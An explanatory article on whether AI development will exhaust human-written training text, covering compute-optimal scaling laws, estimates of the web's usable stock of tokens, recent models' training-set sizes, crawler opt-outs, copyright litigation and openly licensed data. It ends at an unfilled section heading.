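# Will AI run short of training data? Human text, everyday speech and data quality

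## Why might AI training run short of data?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them mostly on text that people wrote for other purposes, including web pages, books, news stories and computer code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the datasets used to train language models grow about 3.7-fold a year and that the largest hold tens of trillions of words. The amount of text people write grows more slowly, so a shortage is possible.

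For a couple of years, developers more or less kept the amount of training text the same and built bigger models. They began to want much more text for each new model after *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the earlier approach wasted computing power.

### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining, its largest stage. The developer feeds the model a huge collection of text, and at every point the model predicts what comes next. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. The training software then adjusts the model slightly so that it would have given the writer's actual continuation a higher probability. After trillions of such corrections, the model has picked up spelling, grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all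 of these help it predict text.

Language models read text as tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rarer one, and in English it averages about 0.8 of a word. Each developer chooses how to split text into tokens, so two developers' counts of the same text can differ by a fifth. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, puts the model's training data at 12.5 trillion tokens by the developer's own method and more than 15 trillion by any of the other methods it compares.

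A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that the software adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, the most of any open model up to then, according to Kimi (2026).

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model that was certain of the right token every time would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent.

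Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP. To make one guess, the computer does roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six model sizes, they landed within about 10 percent of this.

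### Bigger model or more text?

A developer usually starts with a budget of a certain number of chips for a certain number of months. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, that budget fixes the product of N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. The developer must then choose between training a large model on little text and training a smaller one on a lot.

Until 2022 most developers used extra computation mainly to train bigger models, not to train on more text. They were following a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who advised that developers with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion.

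Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, checked the advice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They first held model size fixed and varied the amount of text. They then held compute fixed and varied model size, and found that the loss was clearly lowest at an intermediate size. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the runs. Each time they found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to how the earlier study measured loss. Training software makes large corrections early in a run and small ones near the end, and Kaplan and colleagues had measured the loss partway through long runs, before the corrections had shrunk. This made training on modest amounts of text look worse than it is and skewed the estimate of how much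 extra text helps.

To test this directly, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is a scaling law, meaning that it predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

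L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as D grows. The other letters are constants estimated in the fit.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the 20 that they used for Chinchilla and with their other two analyses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348,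 B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, which puts the best ratio near 20.

The corrected constants explain why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. Gopher has a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13, for a total of 0.18. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each, for a total of 0.16, with nearly the same amount of computation. Gopher was a large model trained on little text for its size. However much its developers enlarged it, the data penalty would have stayed at 0.13 unless they added text. In the formula, a shortage of data would mean that developers could no longer reduce the data penalty, however much they spent.

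### Twenty tokens per parameter

Compute-optimal training splits a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text so that the loss is as low as possible. At the best split, a 1% increase in parameters (N) would lower the loss as much as a 1% increase in training tokens (D), since either takes the same extra compute. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of D to N hardly changes with scale, which is why there is a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

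A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens, or about 16 trillion English words. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 120,000 years to read them. Training the model takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues projected similar figures of 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. For scale, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run it then knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

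If training compute rises a hundredfold, the model's size and its training text each have to rise tenfold, because the two must grow in proportion and compute grows with their product. A model with 1 trillion parameters and about 20 trillion tokens of text would become one with 10 trillion parameters and about 200 trillion tokens. That is the same order of magnitude as Common Crawl, the large public archive of the web, before the junk is filtered out. Demand for text grows only with the square root of compute, but compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

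Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2 percent from those a standard formula gives. They refitted the law under three readings of the counts, and the ratio stayed around 20 each time. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Skaling*, raise a more serious problem. The law adds the two penalties, as if the value of extra text did not depend on the size of the model. In two large sets of training runs, they found that enlarging the model and the text together helps more than the law predicts. Their amended law, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a power below 1, makes smaller errors where size and text are badly out of balance.

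The amendment also changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but not always in the same direction. In one set of runs, the best ratio falls as compute grows, so 100 times the compute would call for roughly 7 times the text instead of 10. In the other set, it rises under the amended law. The amendment makes little difference on the original Chinchilla measurements. So 20 tokens per parameter is a fair starting point for a rough calculation but a poor guide to any particular model, because the best ratio depends on the model's design and the text. Whether the ratio rises or falls, more compute still calls for much more text.

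Developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises the cost of training but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. A developer who expects many users will therefore train a small model on far more tokens than the rule calls for. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 1,900 per parameter.

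A change in model design also increases the demand for training data. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters on each token, and the compute needed for training depends on that active share. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, like the one in the example above, but with only 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, that took about 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek thus used more text than the worked example calls for, with about a twelfth of the compute.

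### From model size to data

Hoffmann and colleagues had already noted that their projections called for far more text than anyone was then using. The point reached a wide audience in July 2022, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted an essay called "chinchilla's wild implications". Nostalgebraist applied the formula to the large models of the day and concluded that they were wastefully big, that they were now limited by data rather than size, and that it was very unclear from the research literature how much text remained. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, the size penalty was about 0.04 and the data penalty 0.19.

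Nostalgebraist's essay used the constants as first published, and so overstated how much larger PaLM's data penalty was than its size penalty. With the corrected constants the gap is much smaller, but the data penalty, at about 0.09, is still more than twice the size penalty. People have discussed training data as a possible limit on AI since the essay appeared.

### The text behind Chinchilla

The supply of training data is uneven across sources, which a total in trillions of tokens doesn't show. Hoffmann and colleagues list the sources they trained Chinchilla on, with each one's share of the 1.4 trillion training tokens and the number of passes training made through it. Dividing the training tokens from a source by the number of passes gives a rough count of its unique tokens.

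| Source | Share of training | Passes | Unique tokens on hand (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own web collection) | 45% | 1.24 | about 510 billion |
| Books | 30% | 0.75 | about 560 billion |
| C4 (public collection of filtered web pages) | 10% | 0.77 | about 180 billion |
| News | 10% | 0.21 | about 670 billion |
| GitHub (computer code) | 4% | 0.13 | about 430 billion |
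| Wikipedia | 1% | 3.40 | about 4 billion |

Wikipedia supplied about 4 billion of some 2.4 trillion unique tokens, or less than 0.2%. The team still trained on it 3.4 times, while they used most of their web text about once and left four fifths of the news unused. They based this mix on how valuable they judged each kind of text to be, with little regard to how much was available. The scaling law treats every token as new and equally useful, so it can't predict how much a model gains from training on the same article a third time. Researchers later fitted a separate law for repeated data.

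All the sources combined contain about an eighth of the text that the 1-trillion-parameter model in the example needs. Any developer working at that scale has to find more text, and can't get more from Wikipedia.

Wikipedia is the standard example of encyclopedic text, which is edited, factual prose written so that a stranger can understand it. Developers value it highly, but there is very little of it. Everyday speech, by contrast, is unscripted talk that isn't meant for an audience, such as a conversation at dinner or on the phone. People produce it all day, but almost none of it reaches a training set because hardly anyone records it. If it were recorded, a model could learn from transcripts made by speech recognition software, or from the sound itself, cut into short slices that each become a speech token. But talk depends on what the speakers can see and already know. If someone in a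 kitchen says "No, the other one", a reader who wasn't there learns almost nothing from the transcript.

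## How much human text exists, and when would training use it all?

*Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI study by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, heavily revised in 2024), estimates the data stock, meaning the total number of tokens of public text that people have written, and compares it with the amount that developers will want for their largest models. In its central forecast, that amount equals the entire stock in 2028. The study estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines hold about 200 times as many tokens as the collections Chinchilla's training data came from, which held about 2.4 trillion unique tokens.

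Training does not destroy text, so any number of developers can train on the same page. The forecast is that in the year when the two lines cross, a developer who keeps to the trend would need every usable token on the public web to train one model.

### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues began by estimating the number of pages in Google's search index. They took 100 words, from common to rare, measured the share of pages containing each one in a large sample of the web, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from individual words were noisy, but their median was 250 billion pages, and the team put a 95 percent chance on the true number lying between 100 billion and 1,200 billion. Google's result counts are also unreliable, since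 the programming interface the team used reports about twice as many results for a word as the ordinary search page does.

The other inputs come from text samples. An average page in Common Crawl, the public web archive, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text (in English, a byte is roughly one letter), and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

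The published estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range and ran a simulation that drew from all the ranges at once. The result is higher than the product of the central values, probably because the ranges are lopsided. The index could be nearly five times the central value of 250 billion pages but is unlikely to be less than two fifths of it.

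They made similar estimates for other collections, converting images and video into the number of text tokens that might carry as much information.

| Collection | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The figure for Common Crawl comes from the same calculation, applied to its 75 billion distinct pages. For the whole web, which includes pages that search engines cannot reach, the team based its estimate on the number of internet users instead of pages. They used statistics from large platforms to estimate that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled that down for earlier years, when fewer people were online, and added up the yearly totals.

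The estimates in the other two rows, for images and video, are much rougher. People take a couple of trillion photographs a year, and the team counted each as 30 tokens, a compromise between an estimate of 3 and the hundreds that image software typically uses. For video, they took the 500 hours that users upload to YouTube every minute, assumed ten years at that rate and 30 tokens per second, and divided by YouTube's 7 percent share of internet traffic. Those inputs multiply to about 4,000 trillion tokens, three times the published figure. The published figure matches a rate of 10 tokens per second. The true value could also be far lower. Villalobos and colleagues note that most of the useful information in a video may be in the words people speak, and speech contains at most 4 or 5 tokens a second.

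Much of the gap between the indexed web and the whole web is text on closed platforms such as Facebook. The team estimates that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that training on both as well as the indexed web would delay running out of text by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of the text from platforms and messaging apps, because it is private, probably of lower quality, and scattered among competing companies.

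Developers also could not easily pay people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, roughly as much as Common Crawl holds. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From 510 trillion to 300 trillion

Much of the web is duplicated or worthless for training. Villalobos and colleagues used two experiments with filtered web text to estimate how much is worth keeping. In one, filtering out about 30 percent of the text produced a dataset that trained better models than hand-picked sources did. In the other, keeping only about a tenth of the text worked best. The team concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. At a middle value of 20 percent, the 510 trillion tokens shrink to about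 100 trillion.

They then raised the estimate, because a model gains something from reading the same text more than once. They measured this in effective data, the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model in a single pass. Earlier experiments had suggested that repetition could multiply effective data by 3 to 15. The team considered 15 unrealistic, since it would take very many passes, and capped the multiplier at 5. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give a range of 2 to 5 in their summary of the revision. A multiplier of about 3 turns 100 trillion usable tokens into 300 trillion effective ones.

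This is where the often-quoted figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from. The paper's summary gives it a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. People sometimes quote the paper's figure of about 400 trillion instead, which is the size of both the stock and the largest training set when they meet in 2028. The 300 trillion describes the stock in 2024. At 5 percent growth a year, it would reach about 365 trillion by 2028, which is close to 400 trillion given how rough all these numbers are. Both figures count the same text more than once, so the 300 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, read several times.

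An independent estimate from the same year was similar. The blog Educating Silicon put all high-quality web text at 60 trillion to 160 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI's filter range implies 50 trillion to 200 trillion. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on Common Crawl and the blogger calls the reasoning behind the blog's figure extremely crude. The blog is more useful for its estimates of text outside the web. Every book ever published, about 180 million titles, would come to some 21 trillion tokens. Academic articles would add about 1 trillion, public computer code about 0.8 trillion and US federal court documents 2.7 trillion. Together, these sources would enlarge the usable stock by about a quarter.

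### How fast the web grows

New text could postpone a shortage if people wrote it fast enough, but the evidence on how fast it is growing is contradictory. The plain text on the average web page grew from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, or nearly 4 percent a year. Yet the number of pages in Google's index has fluctuated around the same level for a decade, although people keep making new ones.

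Villalobos and colleagues suggest several explanations. Between 2 and 16 percent of web links stop working each year, so old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Google may be keeping its index at a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages. Google and Common Crawl may also be missing growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. English makes up 45 percent of pages in Common Crawl, but one estimate puts it at 20 percent of web content. If that estimate is right, the stock would be about 2.25 times larger.

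Other evidence also suggests slow growth. The number of internet users rises by 2 to 4 percent a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6 percent, and Twitter users post at about the same rate as they used to. The team settled on 0 to 10 percent a year for the total. Their conclusion would hold even if this estimate were too low. If the web grew by 20 percent a year instead of 10 percent, it would be 2.4 times larger after a decade, and training sets grow by about that much in one year.

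### How fast demand grows

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and weighted them equally. The first extends the historical trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.0. The largest in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens.

The second starts from compute. A compute-optimal model has 20 training tokens for each parameter, so N = D/20. Putting that into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

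D = √(20C/6)

The team combined this with a forecast of the compute used in the largest training runs. The forecast allows for limits on electricity, chip production and money, so its projected growth slows after about 2030.

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces both projections. Ten trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year for four years becomes 10 × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens in 2028, just past the 300 trillion mark. The second projection starts from compute. The team expected the largest run to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the formula gives √(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion tokens. The median year of 2028 comes from the whole simulation, and the team's 80 percent interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

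In the paper's 2022 version, the team forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens of such text, half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers and half from the web. The team revised its forecast after two findings. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated text, which made the stock about 5 times larger, and models turned out to benefit from training on the same text more than once, which added another factor of 2 to 5. The 2022 forecast failed because the team had been too strict about which text counts, and later discoveries about training could also shift the 2028 date.

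### More text per parameter, or less

Villalobos and colleagues define overtraining as using more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the formula assumes. With the same compute, using 5 times as many tokens per parameter takes √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text. Demand already grows about 2.4-fold a year, so this brings the date forward by about one year, to 2027. Using 100 times as many tokens per parameter takes 10 times as much text and brings the date forward to 2025.

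How much developers will overtrain depends on what their customers want. The team modelled a company that divides a fixed compute budget between training a model and selling its output, and varied how strongly customers respond to price and quality. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to a factor of 100. The team thought a factor of 5 was a reasonable guess. Llama 3 70B, a large model for its time, was overtrained by a factor of about 10.

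Once text is scarce, the opposite policy becomes attractive, because a developer with no more text to add can still enlarge the model. Under the scaling law, 300 trillion tokens leave a data penalty of about 0.010, and the compute-optimal model for that much text has 15 trillion parameters and a size penalty of about 0.012. Enlarging the model further could at most remove the size penalty, so the loss above the unavoidable minimum could fall by only about half. The team estimated that this gain would roughly match that of two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. It would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and they expected it to keep progress going, at a falling rate, for three to six years.

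### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

The trend of 2.4-fold annual growth from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 implies 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often publish how many tokens they trained on. Epoch AI lists most of these totals for models up to August 2025. Later totals come from the developers' own reports (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026; *Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026; *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA, 2026; and *DeepSeek-V4*), except the total for GLM-5, which comes from *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* in Recode China AI, a newsletter on Chinese AI.

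| Year | Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Trend for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 16 | 10 |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 18 | 10 |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30 | 24 |
| 2025 | Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 36 | 24 |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 15.5 | 24 |
| 2025 | GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 23 | 24 |
| 2026 | Solar Open (Upstage) | 19.7 | 58 |
| 2026 | GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 28.5 | 58 |
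| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 25 | 58 |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 20 | 58 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 33 | 58 |

Open models were ahead of the trend in early 2025 and well behind it in 2026. Alibaba doubled its total between September 2024 and April 2025, but none of the later models in the table exceeds Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained its larger 2026 model on less text than its smaller one. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, although the larger has almost four times as many active parameters. Under the 20-token rule, the larger model would have been trained on proportionally more text. DeepSeek more likely assembled one large collection and trained both models on nearly all of it.

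These totals also overstate how much human text developers use, because they count each pass through a dataset separately. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a total of some 23 trillion training tokens. About 5.5 trillion of them come from eleven datasets, mostly code, mathematics and specialised material, that hold only about 1.7 trillion tokens but were each used two to six times. Datasets can also contain duplicates. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered English web text, has 15 trillion tokens, but only 3 or 4 trillion would remain after removing every duplicate, according to Educating Silicon.

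Many of the tokens are also synthetic, meaning that models wrote them. Solar Open's developers generated 4.5 trillion such tokens, and the synthetic share reached 64 percent in the later phases of training. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA describes a mixture in which filtered and synthetic web text together supply about half of the first 15 trillion tokens. New human writing adds much less. When NVIDIA updated its collection of GitHub code, it gained 173 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what it trained the model on. So demand for human text has probably grown more slowly than the totals in the table, which have been flat for a year.

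The companies with the most compute publish much less, so the table may miss the largest training sets. Their size can be estimated indirectly from compute. If xAI had spent all of the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 on compute-optimal pretraining, the formula would put its training set at about 41 trillion tokens. The estimate would be lower if some of the compute went to later stages of training, and higher if the model was overtrained. Epoch AI's list also credits gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with 150 trillion tokens, four times Qwen3's total. That figure appears to be derived from the model's estimated compute and small number of active parameters, and it is too high if some of the compute went to anything besides pretraining. It is weak evidence that a training set of that size exists.

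The compute side of the forecast has held up better. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still lists training compute as growing fivefold a year. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, so the formula implies that training sets should grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to the historical 2.4. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, fivefold yearly growth would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the spring of 2028, as Villalobos and colleagues expected. If compute alone determined when text ran short, the date would still be 2028. But the developers who publish their figures have stopped adding text in step with compute.

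### What moves the date

Because demand multiplies every year, even large errors in the estimated stock shift the date by only a few years. Doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months. The next table starts from the same calculation (10 trillion tokens in 2024, 2.4-fold annual growth and a fixed stock of 300 trillion) and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years from 2024 until demand equals the stock |
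|---|---|
| Central figures | 3.9 |
| Stock of 100 trillion, as when repetition adds nothing | 2.6 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion | 5.3 |
| Demand grows 1.9-fold a year | 5.3 |
| Demand grows 3.0-fold a year | 3.1 |
| Five times as many tokens per parameter | 3.0 |
| Only Common Crawl available (about 80 trillion effective tokens) | 2.4 |
| Demand restarts from DeepSeek's 33 trillion in 2026 | 4.5 |

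Varying either the growth rate or the size of the stock across its plausible range moves the date by about the same amount, and the date stays between 2026 and 2030. The number of tokens per parameter could matter more than either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run with Grok 4's compute would have needed about 240 trillion tokens in 2025, which is most of the effective stock. Either the developers of the largest models use far fewer tokens per parameter than DeepSeek does, or they reached the limit some time ago and adapted, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

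A slowdown in compute would push the date back. Epoch AI finds that leading developers have been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4 times a year, which has supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. They could use more chips instead, but the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The top companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI expects to become harder within a few years. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year from the start of 2027 instead of fivefold, the largest run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2029, about a year later than it otherwise would.

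The Common Crawl row is closest to most developers' situation, since few have anything like Google's index. Common Crawl covers roughly a quarter of the indexed web, and Educating Silicon estimates that it contains about 33 trillion tokens of good-quality text in all languages, counting some duplicates, as FineWeb does. The largest open models train on about that many tokens. Their training data also includes code, books and synthetic text, so the match is partly coincidence, but the limited supply of Common Crawl text is a plausible reason their totals have levelled off. A developer can run out of text it is able to collect years before all existing text has been used.

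## How much of this text can developers use?

The estimate of about 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web accounts for duplicates and for text too poor to train on. It assumes that developers are free to use everything else. But some website owners refuse access to programs that collect pages for AI training, and authors and publishers have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. AI models also write a growing share of new pages. The estimate leaves out printed books and private messages, which would raise the total.

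### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

Companies collect web pages with crawlers, which are programs that follow links and save the pages they find. A site's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers the owner wants to keep out. A crawler can ignore the file, though the major search engines' crawlers obey it.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, tracked these refusals over time. Its paper *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 sites that supplied three widely used training collections, using archived copies of their files from 2016 to April 2024. A site counted as closed if it completely blocked the crawler of at least one major AI organisation. The share of the collections' tokens that came from closed sites rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the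 roughly 4,000 sites that supply the most text, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. The rise began right after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in the summer of 2023. Many more sites restrict crawling or reuse in their terms of service. These terms covered 45 to 55 percent of the tokens, but most crawlers ignore them.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that sites would close off another 2 to 4 percent of tokens by April 2025, which was about right. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8 percent of the tokens. The developers of a Swiss open model did the same to their own data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that sites in their English and multilingual collections blocked GPTBot more often than any other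 crawler.

Both teams applied the refusals to old pages as well as new ones, though few developers have to do this. Common Crawl follows the robots.txt in place when its crawler visits, so its older snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers.

Later measurements count sites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot completely, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand. Ordinary sites opt out much less often. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026 and found that between 0.7 and 3.8 percent opted out, depending on the country. These figures are somewhat too low because the sites came from Common Crawl's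 records, which rarely include sites that block Common Crawl. A random sample of Slovak domains suggested that the records miss about a third of that country's opt-outs.

Many owners whose sites refuse AI training did not make that choice themselves. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its customers' sites in August or September 2026, and this default accounts for 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs. In the European Union, developers may mine text unless the owner has refused in a machine-readable form, but whether a platform's default counts as the owner's refusal is still an open legal question.

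Site owners can also refuse crawlers in ways that robots.txt doesn't show. Cloudflare, which carries over 16 percent of internet traffic, can block crawlers inside its own network. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, while Lawenda describes the change more narrowly, as a question that Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains. Cloudflare found that the share of its protected sites that GPTBot reached fell from 35 to 29 percent in a year, as more customers blocked the crawler. Owners have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers. In mid-2025 Google sent a site one human visitor for about every 14 pages it crawled, and OpenAI sent one for every 1,700.

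So far, losing this text seems to have had little effect on models' general ability. Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the closed sites and one without. The models averaged 42.5 and 42.8 percent on ten general tests. A third model, trained without 1,158 news publishers as well, scored 42.6, probably because other sites republish much of what news publishers write. Leaving out the medical publishers that refuse crawlers did reduce medical knowledge. Models this small learn few rare facts, so a larger model might lose more.

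### What US courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no US appeals court had ruled on whether developers may train a generative model on copyrighted text without permission. The cases depend on whether such training is fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying based on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

Two California trial judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, according to the law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence presented. He warned that authors could win a better-prepared case by showing that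 AI output floods the market for their books, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

The first appellate ruling went against the developer, but it concerned a different kind of product. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit decided that ROSS Intelligence had no right to train a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a rival service. The court distinguished this case from those about generative models because the ROSS tool could not write new text. It also counted the loss of a possible market in training licences as harm to Westlaw's owner. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the California rulings. Chhabria rejected the lost-licence argument as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has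 to decide. The Third Circuit did not address that objection.

The largest open case combines about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). On December 4 the Second Circuit voted two to one to revive a related suit by two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet. The court decided only that the sites have the right to sue, as Infobae's *Un tribunal de apelaciones reactivó la demanda de dos medios contra OpenAI* (2026) explains.

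### Text that anyone may use

To avoid the dispute, a developer could train only on text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for any use. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected as much of this text as they could verify. Their 30 sources include research papers, government documents, old books, computer code, wikis and transcripts of 470,000 hours of YouTube video. They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use and text written by a model. The collection is mostly English and totals 7.6 terabytes, or about 1.9 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token. That is less than the 2.4 trillion unique tokens in the dataset used for Chinchilla, and about 6 percent of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model.

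The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. The model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat comparable models on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on code and academic knowledge but worse on two tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues note that one of those tests is easier for models familiar with personal blogs, hobbies and sports, which their sources barely cover.

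Openly licensed text is therefore good enough for a model of 2023 size, but its limited supply is the obstacle to going further. To reach 2 trillion tokens after filtering, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

### Printed books, archives and private messages

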